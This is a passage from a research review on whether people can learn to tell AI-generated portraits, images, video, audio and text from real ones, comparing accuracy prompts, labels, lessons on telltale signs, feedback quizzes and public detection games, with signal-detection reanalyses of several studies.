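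Some people can tell real portraits from AI-generated ones, an ability that a prompt could draw on. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people in their twenties correctly judged 88.5% of a set of portraits that included AI-generated ones from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Across all ages in the study, accuracy was about 85% for both real and generated portraits. An ideal prompt would work well with this audience and these pictures. But most participants were under 40, and all of them had been asked to judge portraits, so the result is little evidence of how well older users would do or how well people would spot a faked disaster scene.

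A delay could help for a different reason, by giving people more time to look. Visitors to a website run by Kamali and colleagues judged pictures better when they had longer to view them. But those visitors were looking for fakes, and someone who isn't may not use a delay before sharing a post to examine the picture. Geissler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 2% of participants systematically checked images for manipulation, such as by zooming in, without being told to. A prompt could tell people to zoom in and check the shadows, but it would then be a short lesson as well as a nudge.

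The wording of the prompt matters too. "Is this accurate?" and "Could this be AI-generated?" are different questions, since an AI-generated picture can be a harmless illustration and a real photograph can carry a false caption. The second question also draws attention only to the risk of taking an AI-generated image for a real one, so it might just make people more suspicious of real photographs.

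Experiments that test prompts to stop and think on AI-generated images or video are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. Results from studies of news headlines can't replace them, because those studies show that inattention is part of the problem when people can already judge the claims. People may not be able to judge many AI-generated images, even when they pay attention.

### Delays, endorsements and reminders to check

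Just making posts harder to share might reduce sharing without improving what people share. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) examined this with a computer simulation of users passing posts to one another. When sharing took more effort, the simulated users shared fewer posts, but the posts were no better on average. Quality rose when the users also learned to recognise good content. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they are a reason to run the field test the paper proposes, but not evidence about real users.

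The effect of a pause seems to depend on what people do during it. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Fazio in which people who stopped to consider why headlines were true or false became less willing to share false ones. *I Think This News Is Accurate* tested a more demanding step, in which participants had to endorse a headline's accuracy. They became less willing to share fake news and more willing to share real news, while their total sharing stayed about the same. This is a better result than a plain accuracy prompt usually produces. But a user who believes an AI-generated photograph is real would still endorse it.

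Reminders to verify partly avoid this difficulty because they send people to other evidence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Xue and colleagues with 1,393 participants. A label that prompted participants to think about accuracy encouraged verification and made them less inclined to share health misinformation. How well people then check depends on whether they know how.

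For AI-generated text, some evidence shows which reminders people would accept. Nguyen and Lee (2026), in *Nudging students to fact-check GenAI outputs*, showed 300 university students in Singapore a video of six ways to encourage them to check a chatbot's answers. Three were simple (email notifications, phone alerts and reminders), and three required more thought (tracking progress, comparing oneself with the class and setting goals). On a seven-point scale, the students rated the simple ones 5.02 for acceptability and the others 4.87. Students with more experience and skill in using AI tools liked both kinds better.

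The gap of 0.15 points is statistically significant but has little practical importance. The students also expected the simple reminders to be slightly more effective (5.18 against 5.00). But nobody in the study used a reminder or checked an answer, so these ratings are opinions about a video. An option that students find acceptable could still be useless, plausibly including a phone alert that is easy to dismiss. The ratings suggest that students would not strongly resist either kind.

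### How labels compare

A label tells people what a prompt asks them to work out. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label. Others had a process label saying how the image was made, a harm label warning that it was false or could mislead, or both.

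Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label saying fact-checkers had judged the post false lowered it by 0.23. In the second, a label with both kinds of information lowered belief the most, by 0.34. Sharing was harder to change. The "AI-generated" label lowered stated willingness to share by only 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and both differences could be due to chance.

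A prompt such as "Could this be AI-generated?" has the same problem. Even if everyone answered it correctly, they would learn only what the label told these participants, which barely affected whether they wanted to share the post. A warning about harm might reduce sharing more. In the first experiment, the "False" label reduced willingness to share, though effects on sharing were weaker in the second.

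Other studies of labels found smaller effects. Li, Yang and Yu, in *Nudging Perceived Credibility*, tested labels on AI-generated content with 236 people and found no significant overall effect on how credible the content seemed. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports that deepfake videos can still influence people who have been told they are fake. That study asked viewers whether a man in a deepfake video was guilty of a crime.

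Labels may also lead users to assume that a platform has checked every unlabelled picture and found it real, even if it has missed some AI-generated ones. Wittenberg and colleagues warn about this "implied authenticity", but they could not test it because each participant saw only one post. For the same reason, their experiments can't show whether labels teach people to recognise AI-generated images without them. To test that, researchers could let people browse labelled posts for some time, then ask them to judge new real and AI-generated images without labels, and compare their results with those of a group that had never seen labels.

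## Does teaching the telltale signs help?

A lesson on telltale signs usually takes between five and thirty minutes. People look at AI-generated pictures with the flaws marked or described, then judge new pictures on their own. In most experiments, they catch more of the AI-generated pictures after the lesson. In some experiments, but not others, they also mistake more real pictures for AI-generated ones. Most of this research uses pictures of faces, and nearly all of it tests people within minutes of the lesson.

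### Five kinds of sign

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues taught American intelligence analysts to look for flaws in generated images, using the team's own five-part classification. Anatomical signs include malformed hands, eyes and teeth. One generated face that Gray and colleagues used for teaching had three incisors instead of the usual four. Stylistic signs include an everyday scene lit like a film still. Functional signs include lettering that doesn't spell anything, and after the lesson one analyst objected to a picture because "doors don't open unto empty space". Violations of physics include a mirror that shows something other than what is in front of it.

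Social and cultural signs, such as a wristwatch in ancient Rome, are the hardest to point to because everything in the picture may be drawn well. Viewers can notice them only if they know something about the setting.

A close-up portrait offers few of these clues because it rarely includes machinery and often leaves out the hands, so lessons about faces use narrower lists. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, told people to examine the ears first, then the eyes, the lower face, the forehead and face shape, and the hair. They based this order on research into how people recognise unfamiliar faces. They also taught people to look for odd skin texture, lopsided features, glasses that merge with the skin and distorted backgrounds.

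None of these signs proves that an image is AI-generated, because compression can smear the skin in a real photograph and poor focus can blur a hand. The analysts' lesson therefore included real photographs with such faults.

### The first lessons used generated faces

The early experiments used portraits made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes faces, and the discriminator, which learns from a large collection of real photographs, classifies each face as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator whenever the discriminator detects a generated face, until the discriminator can no longer pick them out. The best-known GANs for faces are Nvidia's StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3.

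In Nightingale and Farid's 2022 experiment, each participant judged 128 faces, drawn from 400 real ones and 400 made with StyleGAN2. Untrained participants did about as well as guessing. Trained participants saw examples of telltale signs beforehand and were told after each answer whether they were right. They scored about 59%, roughly ten points higher than the untrained group. Their accuracy didn't improve during the test, so the feedback probably added little.

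Bray and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2023. As Gray and colleagues describe it, one group looked at faces labelled as generated, a second read advice about common flaws, and a third read the advice and received reminders throughout. All three scored around 60%, against 51% for an untrained group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The two experiments found similar gaps, nine points in one and ten in the other, which could reflect the same modest benefit, although Bray and colleagues could not distinguish theirs from chance. Kamali and colleagues read the 2023 result as evidence that written checklists don't work without pictures and feedback. They may be right, since other studies of fixed rules have also had inconsistent results, but this experiment alone isn't enough to establish that.

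### More fakes caught, and more real faces accused

Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, tested three lessons on 237 randomly assigned American adults. The first taught three signs: faulty accessories such as earrings, blotchy skin and distorted backgrounds. The second let people press one button to see three real faces and then another to see a generated face, which was presented as made from faces like those, but it taught no signs. The third combined the two.

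Everyone judged 16 real and 16 generated faces before the lesson and a different 32 faces after it. They then had another lesson of the same type and a final test. Across the three groups, accuracy on generated faces rose from 52.0% to 71.3% after one lesson, while accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59.2%. Calculated from these accuracies, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.41 to 0.80, so people got better at telling the two kinds apart. The criterion (c) also moved from about 0.15 to −0.16, which means people went from slightly reluctant to say "fake" to slightly inclined to say it.

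Chen and colleagues took their StyleGAN2 faces from Nightingale and Farid's collection. These faces had no obvious flaws, while many of the team's own StyleGAN3 faces did. Before the lesson, people called about 36% of both the StyleGAN2 faces and the real faces fake, so they could not tell them apart. After the lesson, they called about 59% of the StyleGAN2 faces and 41% of the real ones fake. Greater suspicion alone would have raised both figures by similar amounts, so some of this gain must be learning, even though all the examples in the lessons came from StyleGAN3.

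A second lesson did not add to the gain. After it, accuracy on generated faces was 70.0%, and accuracy on real faces had fallen further, to 56.8%. That further drop occurred mainly among people who had only studied the signs, whose accuracy on real faces fell from 59.1% to 54%. In the other two groups, it fell by about one percentage point.

The difference was larger among people who had scored above the median in the opening test. By the end, those taught only the signs correctly judged 53.7% of real faces, compared with about 70% to 72% in the other groups. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the signs-only lesson never showed a real face, so people learned the signs of a fake but not what an ordinary real face looks like. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on an exploratory analysis of part of the sample.

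After the lesson, people's confidence in their judgments of generated faces rose from 77% to 85%. Their confidence about real faces stayed at about 80%, even though they judged those faces less accurately.

The main weakness of this experiment is that it had no untrained group, since everyone had some kind of lesson.

Rehman and colleagues did include an untrained group. Their 184 volunteers, recruited mainly in Denmark and Germany, each judged 32 faces in the spring of 2024. Halfway through, 95 had the lesson and the other 89 were offered a five-minute coffee break. Half of the generated faces came from StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model.

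The untrained group, who drank coffee during the break, scored 68.1% before it and 68.3% after, so practice alone seems not to have helped. The trained group improved from 67.4% to 71.1%. It finished 2.8 points ahead of the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

This difference is small because two larger ones partly cancel out. After the lesson, the trained group recognised 79.1% of generated faces, against 58.3% in the untrained group, but judged only 63.2% of real faces correctly, against 78.4%. Almost all of the improvement on generated faces came from StyleGAN2 faces, where recognition rose from 25% to 63%. The volunteers already recognised 89% of the diffusion faces before the lesson, so they had little room to improve. The test contained only four pictures of each type in each half, so these results could depend heavily on which pictures were used.

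By a rough calculation from the group averages, the lesson raised d′, the ability to tell real from fake, by only about 0.15, and lowered c, the threshold for calling something fake, by about 0.52. Most of the improvement in catching fakes therefore came from people being readier to say "fake". Rehman and colleagues call this "increased sensitivity", but in signal detection theory that term refers to d′.

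### Five minutes of training

Gray and colleagues gave one of the shortest lessons, lasting about five minutes. Participants saw six StyleGAN3 faces with a written note on what was wrong with each, judged ten faces with feedback, and looked at the six examples again. In the test, they saw 80 new generated faces and 80 real ones for up to ten seconds each.

Untrained people of ordinary ability called 31% of the generated faces fake, while a separate, trained group called 51% of them fake. But the trained group's ability to tell generated faces from real ones was no different from guessing (d′ = −0.07). The published averages imply that it also called about 51% of the real faces fake.

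Untrained viewers did worse than guessing, with a d′ of −0.49. They judged roughly 46% of real faces to be AI-generated, but only 31% of generated ones. Researchers call this tendency to find generated faces more convincing than real ones "AI hyperrealism." The training removed this tendency, but viewers still could not tell real faces from generated ones.

Gray and colleagues also tested super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Those without training detected 41% of generated faces and performed at chance. Those with training detected 64%, with a d′ of 0.74, and by the same rough calculation their false alarm rate stayed at about 37%. A lesson on telltale signs is supposed to produce this result, but few people are super-recognisers.

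Trained people of ordinary ability also took longer to answer, about 3.0 seconds per face instead of 1.6. Those who took longer tended to do better, so the lesson may work partly by slowing people down. The trained and untrained groups were recruited separately, not assigned at random, so they may have differed in other ways.

### What the intelligence analysts gained

The most encouraging published result for this kind of lesson comes from the 32 American intelligence analysts. Kamali and colleagues report that half an hour of training raised accuracy by nine points from 72%, and by 14 points on real photographs. But the figures in the paper don't support the implication that this lesson did the opposite of the others and helped mainly by teaching people to trust real pictures.

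The researchers divided pictures from their public website into two sets, A and B. Some analysts judged 40 pictures from set A before the lesson and 40 from set B afterwards, while the others judged the sets in the reverse order.

Set A was easier. Suppose the training adds T points and set A is D points easier than set B. The analysts who went from B to A then gain T + D, and those who went from A to B gain T − D. The average of the two gains is T, the effect of the training. Their difference is 2D, which depends only on the pictures.

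The analysts who went from B to A improved by about ten points, from 68% to 78%, and those who went from A to B improved by about one, from 72% to 73%. The nine-point figure is the difference between these two gains, and their average is 5.5 points. The table shows the same calculations for the two kinds of picture, using the paper's rounded results.

| | Gain from B to A | Gain from A to B | Difference, reported as the training effect | Average, the better estimate |
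|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |
| AI-generated | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Real | 10 | −4 | 14 | 3 |

Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The predicted accuracy after training is 82%, but neither group scored above 78%. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more gained 2.0. Three groups of similar size with these gains can't average nine points. For portraits, the reported improvement is 39.8 points from a starting accuracy of 69.3%, which would put accuracy above 100%.

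Like the others, this lesson helped mainly with AI-generated pictures. It is still one of the better results, because the analysts did not become noticeably worse at judging real ones. Averaged over the two sets, they caught about 78% of the AI-generated pictures before training and 86% after it, and mistook about 36% of the real ones for AI-generated before and 33% after. The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages the sets correctly, shows a clear rise of 0.36 in d′ (p = 0.003) and a small shift of 0.12 towards saying "AI" that could be chance.

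Swapping the sets can't rule out practice as an explanation, because the experiment had no untrained analysts and every analyst had judged 40 pictures before the second test. Practice is a less likely explanation given that the coffee drinkers in Rehman and colleagues' experiment did not improve after judging 16 faces, but they were a different group looking at simpler pictures. Kamali and colleagues did not test the analysts again later.

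The analysts' comments suggest that they learned something from the lesson. Mentions of anatomy fell from 58% of comments to 44%, and mentions of functional flaws rose from 30% to 39%. Comments also became more specific. Before the lesson, an analyst might just write "fingers". Afterwards, one wrote "chair seats don't levitate, usually". But mentions of physics fell from 20% to 7%, even though the lesson covered physics. Only 11 analysts left comments both before and after, so part of the change may come from who chose to comment.

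The four experiments can now be compared on the same measures. A fall in c means that people said "fake" more readily.

| Source | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, before and after one lesson | 52% → 71% | 36% → 41% | +0.39 | −0.32 |
| Rehman and colleagues, untrained and trained groups | 58% → 79% | 22% → 37% | +0.15 | −0.52 |
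| Gray and colleagues, ordinary ability, separate groups | 31% → 51% | about 46% → 51% | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers, separate groups | 41% → 64% | about 37% → 36% | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Kamali and colleagues, before and after training | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | +0.36 | −0.12 |

The changes in the first two rows are rough estimates from group averages. Sensitivity rose in every experiment, but only slightly in the one with a randomly assigned untrained group, which is a reason for caution about the gains in the others.

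The experiments differ more in how suspicious people became. Showing people real examples might prevent that suspicion. The analysts saw seven real photographs among 57 pictures, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment the groups that saw real faces did better. But Gray and colleagues' participants practised on both real and generated faces, and still became more likely to say "fake". The analysts' pictures also contained far more to inspect than a cropped face, and the analysts spent an average of 27 seconds on each. Nobody has varied these features separately.

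The format of the lesson matters too. Annotated pictures did best among the five formats that Geissler and colleagues compared.

### Teaching the whole face instead of its flaws

Someone who wants to deceive people can discard pictures with visible flaws, so Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to attend to the overall impression a face makes (*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*).

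The six qualities chosen were symmetry, proportionality, attractiveness, distinctiveness, memorability and expressiveness. StyleGAN faces tend to look more average than real ones, scoring higher on the first three qualities and lower on the last three.

Psychologists explain this with a "face space", in which each face is a point and each dimension is a feature, such as the width of the nose. The average face lies in the middle, and more distinctive faces lie further out. Most real faces have fairly typical features, so a generator's training photographs contain many examples of these and few of any particular unusual feature. According to Gray and colleagues, training a GAN reinforces this concentration near the average.

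Blending photographs helps show why average faces tend to be symmetrical. One person's left eyebrow is a little high and another's a little low. If such deviations are independent, averaging 100 faces shrinks the typical deviation to a tenth of its size, and the blend looks more symmetrical than almost anyone in it. GANs don't literally blend photographs, but Tanaka, one of the researchers, made a similar comparison in the Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*, saying that faces look more attractive the more of them someone morphs together.

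Untrained people notice these qualities but draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller and colleagues asked 610 adults about them and found that they took typical, well-proportioned faces to be human and odd ones to be artificial. A computer model using the same attributes was highly accurate, so the attributes do distinguish generated faces from real ones. Misreading them would explain how people can do worse than chance.

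The usual lessons may reinforce this error. Rehman and colleagues told participants that a lopsided or disproportionate face might be a sign of AI. Generated faces can have such flaws, but real faces are less symmetrical on average. Advice like this could partly explain why the trained volunteers mistook so many real faces for generated ones, although the experiment did not test this.

Dawel and colleagues trained 45 people in a laboratory in Australia. Each person saw about 100 faces, labelled as human or AI-generated, and rated them on the six qualities. Nobody told them how each quality differed between human and generated faces, so they had to work this out from the labels. The tests before and after training used new faces. In one test, participants had to pick out the generated face from a group of three, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

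In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues report that 45 participants were right 40% of the time on average before training and 80% afterwards. All of them improved, and a few came close to a perfect score. As with Gray and colleagues' pairs of faces, greater suspicion can't explain this result, but the test also can't show how often trained people would mistake a real face seen on its own for an AI-generated one.

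In the researchers' control study, people took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. A team in Canada then repeated the training online. Mah, quoted in MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, says the improvement there was just as large. The article describes it as a rise of nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour, so the doubling from 40% to 80% may not be typical of every test.

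Even so, this gain is much larger than lessons on flaws have produced in people of ordinary ability. Gray and colleagues' five-minute lesson only brought such people up to chance on StyleGAN3 faces. When they had to choose between a real and a generated face, trained participants were right 48% of the time and untrained participants 42%. The two studies used different faces and tests, and Dawel and colleagues' training was several times longer, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the six qualities.

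Research on super-recognisers offers some independent support for the idea. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that they are slightly better than others at spotting generated faces because they unconsciously pick up on averageness. This fits Gray and colleagues' finding that super-recognisers gained at least as much from the lesson on flaws as other people did, which would be surprising if their advantage had already come from spotting flaws.

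A similar programme, DISCERN-AI, tells people explicitly which features suggest that a face is AI-generated and which suggest that it is real. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), it takes 15 to 20 minutes and teaches that proportionate, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be generated and memorable ones more likely to be real. It also teaches people to treat a highly polished image as a warning sign and to ignore smiles and smooth skin.

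The advice about skin contradicts many lists of telltale signs, including the analysts' lesson, in which waxy skin counted as evidence of AI. Both could be right about their own pictures, because the signs depend on the generator. The analysts looked at images from diffusion models, while DISCERN-AI uses faces from StyleGAN2.

In four experiments with 661 participants, *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* found that a 20-minute training called DISCERN-AI raised people's performance from below chance to above it. The University of Southampton reports that hits rose and false alarms fell. Computer models that used the same clues reached 94% accuracy, higher than the trained people, so the clues contain more information than people learned to use. Unlike the other studies here, this one retested people after 20 days, in two of its experiments.

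Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will remain useful cues for longer than flaws, because averageness comes from how generators learn. This argument is reasonable for a GAN trained on portraits, but less clear for a system that makes a face from a written description, since a user can ask for a crooked nose or an unusual expression. The training used only StyleGAN3 faces, and Dawel says in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that the team does not yet know whether it works for other generators. The team is also still working on making the benefits last.

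The results also don't establish that looking for the six qualities caused the improvement. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* gives that explanation, but participants also saw about 100 faces labelled with the correct answer. People can learn a lot from labelled examples alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 39 of the 72 people who had studied only real and generated faces later named at least one of the telltale signs taught to the other groups. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show another group the same labelled faces and ask them to rate something irrelevant, such as how old each person looks.

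## Do quizzes and practice with feedback help?

Dawel and colleagues showed people faces that were already labelled. In a quiz, people guess before they see the label, and finding out whether they were right should gradually change what they look for.

Some quizzes also explain the answer. In *The voice you hear is always genuine. Has the video been manipulated?*, a public game from the German security research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, players watch clips with genuine sound and decide whether the picture is fake. After each answer, they learn what kind of fake it was and what gave it away. The institute promises that players get better as they go.

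Other quizzes aim only to make people aware of what AI can generate, which they can do even if players never get better at spotting it. WhichFaceIsReal, an early public quiz, showed a real face beside a generated one. Bergstrom, one of its makers, told the World Economic Forum (2019) that the team wanted to let people know such faces were now possible.

### Exposure, feedback and instruction

Exposure, feedback and instruction are easy to confuse in a quiz. Exposure means seeing AI-generated and authentic items, with or without labels; feedback means finding out whether one's own answer was right; and instruction means learning why. Many experiments combine them. Gray and colleagues pointed out flaws and also marked people's practice answers. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, gave 524 people a short video and then practice questions with explained answers,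 so we can't tell from either study which part helped.

*Detecting AI-Generated Images* (Doornbos, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, tested whether looking at labelled pictures helps on its own. Of the 194 participants, 91 first looked at 78 labelled pictures for five seconds each, half of them real and half made by the image generators Midjourney 6.1 and Grok. Everyone then judged 42 new pictures. Those who had seen the labelled pictures got 57.2% right, and the others got 57.1%. The margin of error was about 2.4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

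The labelled pictures made people more likely to say "AI" but no better at recognising it. The group that saw them had a hit rate of 59%, against 47% in the other group, but also a higher false alarm rate, at 44% against 33%. By a rough calculation from these averages, sensitivity (d′) was 0.37 in both groups, while the criterion (c) was −0.03 in the exposed group and 0.27 in the other.

This result makes it less likely that labelled examples alone produced the large gain that Dawel and colleagues found. But the faces in their study all came from one generator, while the Groningen pictures included landscapes, everyday scenes and staged portraits, so the Groningen participants may have had no common pattern to learn. In contrast to the Groningen result, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* reports that its 192 participants became significantly more accurate after a short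 phase of learning from examples.

Feedback has a better record in randomised experiments. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, had 496 people judge nine real faces and nine made with StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. The 233 people who got feedback during the test recognised 70.9% of the generated faces, compared with 60.4% for the rest. Both groups judged about 75% of the real faces correctly, so feedback did not make people more likely to mistake real faces for generated ones. These averages include the first few faces, which people judged after little or no feedback, so the benefit may have been larger by the end of the test.

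Feedback also seems to help with text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and picked the one a person had written. Those who got immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Many had started with wrong ideas about AI-generated text, such as how rigid its style would be. They had to choose one text from each pair, so becoming more suspicious of all texts can't explain the gain.

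Geissler and colleagues tested ten practice items with feedback on AI-generated images and found no significant gain. They suggest that ten items may be too few.

### Does an explanation add anything?

*Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) is the most direct comparison of feedback with and without instruction. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to three groups; 268 people finished. Each person judged 16 real photographs and 16 edited ones. One group got no feedback, the second learned whether each answer was right, and the third also got a short lesson on the kind of edit involved when they made a mistake.

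The edited pictures were of four kinds. "Erase-fill" removes something and fills the gap, "copy-move" copies one part of a picture onto another part, "splicing" joins parts of different pictures, and "touch-up" makes small changes such as smoothing or colour correction. The table shows the share of correct answers. The figures for real photographs are calculated from the paper's other results.

| | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback and lesson |
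|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-fill | 40.1% | 61.7% | 57.4% |
| Copy-move | 56.7% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Splicing | 62.1% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| Touch-up | 65.0% | 67.0% | 74.4% |
| Real photographs | about 57% | about 70% | about 69% |
| All 32 images | 56.3% | 69.0% | 69.6% |

Feedback added about four correct answers out of 32. Adding lessons to the feedback made almost no further difference, and the gap between the two feedback groups could easily be due to chance. Hoq and colleagues had expected the lessons to help, and suggest that the lessons were too short and simple.

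Touch-ups are a possible exception. Feedback alone made no significant difference to how well people spotted them, but people who also got the lessons did significantly better than the group without feedback. People may learn little on their own from a slightly smoothed picture, so they may need to be told what to look for. But touch-ups were only one of four kinds of edit, and the pattern may not hold up in another sample.

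People who received feedback caught more edited photographs and, most encouragingly, mistook fewer real ones for edited ones. By a rough calculation, d′ (the ability to tell edited from real) rose from about 0.32 to 0.99, while c (the bias toward one answer) stayed close to zero. Among people of ordinary ability, none of the lessons on telltale signs that allow the same calculation did as well.

However, Hoq and colleagues measured accuracy only while people were still getting feedback. In an exploratory analysis, the two feedback groups together were already 0.53 correct answers ahead after the first four images. That lead of 13 percentage points per image was the same as over the whole test, even though nobody had received feedback before the first image. People may have learned almost everything from their first two or three answers, or they may have tried harder because they knew they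 would be marked. A later test without feedback would have helped to separate these explanations.

The pictures came from an online forum whose members edit one another's photographs. The paper doesn't say whether a participant could see both an edited picture and its original. If so, feedback on the first would have revealed the answer for the second.

These results may not apply to fully generated images either. Editing a real photograph can leave a mismatch, such as a spliced figure lit from the wrong side. A fully generated image may have no such mismatch, because one process makes the whole picture. The experiment with StyleGAN faces is more relevant to AI-generated media, but its generator is years out of date.

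### Do people who keep playing get better?

Public games have far more players than most experiments, and several show improvement within a session. In "Detect Fakes", a game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, players saw two photographs, chose the one from which an AI model had removed an object, and then saw the answer. Groh, Epstein and colleagues report in *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019) that players who saw at least ten pairs were right 78% of the time on the first and 88% on the tenth, after which accuracy levelled off. Those ten pairs took 74 seconds on average.

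The pairs came in random order, so later ones weren't systematically easier. The improvement also remained when the researchers compared each player only with themselves and left out images the player had already seen. But the altered images started as visitors' uploads, while the untouched ones came from a standard research collection, so players may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart.

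Players' accuracy followed a comparable curve in a similar game with recorded speech. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) tracked people who played at least 20 rounds, with feedback after each. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 80% over the first ten rounds and then stopped improving. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the follow-up with newer AI voices, reports 67.0% accuracy in players' first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15.

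Some of the second gain could come from weaker players dropping out rather than from learning. The follow-up began with 1,768 players, and only 136 were left by round 50. If half the players were right 63% of the time, the other half 71%, and nobody learned anything, the average would still rise from 67% to 71% once the weaker half left. The 2021 analysis avoids this problem by following the same people throughout, but people who play 20 rounds are probably keener than most and may learn faster.

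Few games report results for returning players, but Pavão (2025) does in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. In this web experiment, 165 users completed 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, drawn from a set of 120. The AI-generated pictures came from Midjourney 7, and Pavão picked the most realistic of several attempts. Average accuracy was 53.3% in first sessions and 53.8% over all sessions, so the 68 repeat sessions averaged about 54.8%.

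The difference of 1.5 points between first and repeat sessions could easily be due to chance. With so few repeat sessions, the data are also compatible with a gain of about five points, but hardly with the ten-point gain in the object-removal game. The paper doesn't report whether players found out which answers were right. If they did, the result is some evidence that feedback doesn't help with hard images; otherwise it shows only that, as expected, exposure without labels does little.

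Repeated images can also make players look better than they are. In Pavão's experiment, a second session would contain about three pictures from the first, on average. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos with feedback, then judge the same 40 again, and later repeated this with a second set. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second. Those gains may come from remembering the answers, because nobody judged new videos after the practice.

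The gains were strikingly small. People had already been told the right answer for every video, yet nearly a third of their judgements were wrong the second time. They corrected about half of their earlier mistakes, but changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones. Making 80 judgements with feedback on the first set also gave them no obvious advantage on the second, although the second set may have been harder.

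*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) counts only each person's first attempt, which avoids the problem of repeat attempts. This suits a study of unaided skill, but it excludes the data that could show whether returning players improve.

The proportion of fakes in the practice items matters too. About half the clips in the speech game were fake, and two thirds of the portraits in the *Human Factors* pool were AI-generated. Feedback in such a game teaches players how common fakes are in the game, as well as what they look like. Someone who learns to expect fakes half the time will do well in the game but call too many real pictures fake in a feed where fakes are rare.

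### How much practice, how varied and how far apart?

Making a single quiz session much longer would probably add little, although research on learning suggests that more practice should help, at least up to a point. In the games with feedback, most of the improvement came within the first 10 to 20 items, and in the experiment with edited photographs it came within the first four.

A long session could even worsen performance, but the evidence for this is weak. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of AI-written news, reports that performance declined after about 30 items. Its figures are inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items would have made at least 5,270 judgements, and it reports only 2,318.

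The order of examples may matter as well. Doornbos describes an experiment in which Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by several artists. People were better at recognising an artist's other work if the artists had alternated than if each artist's paintings had been shown in a block. Alternation probably helps because it draws attention to the differences between neighbouring examples. Doornbos also alternated examples, always showing a real picture after an AI-generated one, but had no group that saw them in blocks. The thesis therefore can't show whether alternation works better for AI images.

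Guo and colleagues partly tested whether variety in training helps. They gave some people specific training on one image generator, with five practice questions, and others general training on five generators, with ten. Each person then judged images from a single generator. On single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy rose by 8.0 points after the specific training and fell by 6.8 points after the general training. On images made through GPT-5, accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the specific training and by 0.6 points after the general training.

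Specific training looks better here, but the test conditions favoured it. People outside an experiment rarely know which generator made a picture. The general group also had fewer practice questions on the generator they were tested on, about two if the ten were evenly spread. Varied practice should help mainly with images from unfamiliar generators, but nobody in this comparison was tested on a generator missing from their training.

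The prediction that spaced practice will help has the least evidence. People usually remember material longer when they spread practice over several days than when they do it all at once. Geissler and colleagues mention spaced practice as a possible remedy for their weak result, but none of these experiments compared it with a single session. In a simple test, two groups would practice with feedback on the same 40 pictures, one group in a single sitting and the other at ten a day for four days. Both groups would then judge new pictures a month later.

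## Do the gains last?

Nearly all the experiments above tested people within an hour of the lesson, while the examples were still fresh. Only a few researchers have tested people again after days or weeks. Their results suggest that some of the benefit can last two or three weeks, though it is hard to say how much. The longest of these experiments on AI-generated media ran for four weeks.

### A short lesson, two weeks later

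Geissler and colleagues ran the most detailed follow-up. They recruited 1,200 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned 200 to each of five short lessons and 200 to a control group that got no lesson.

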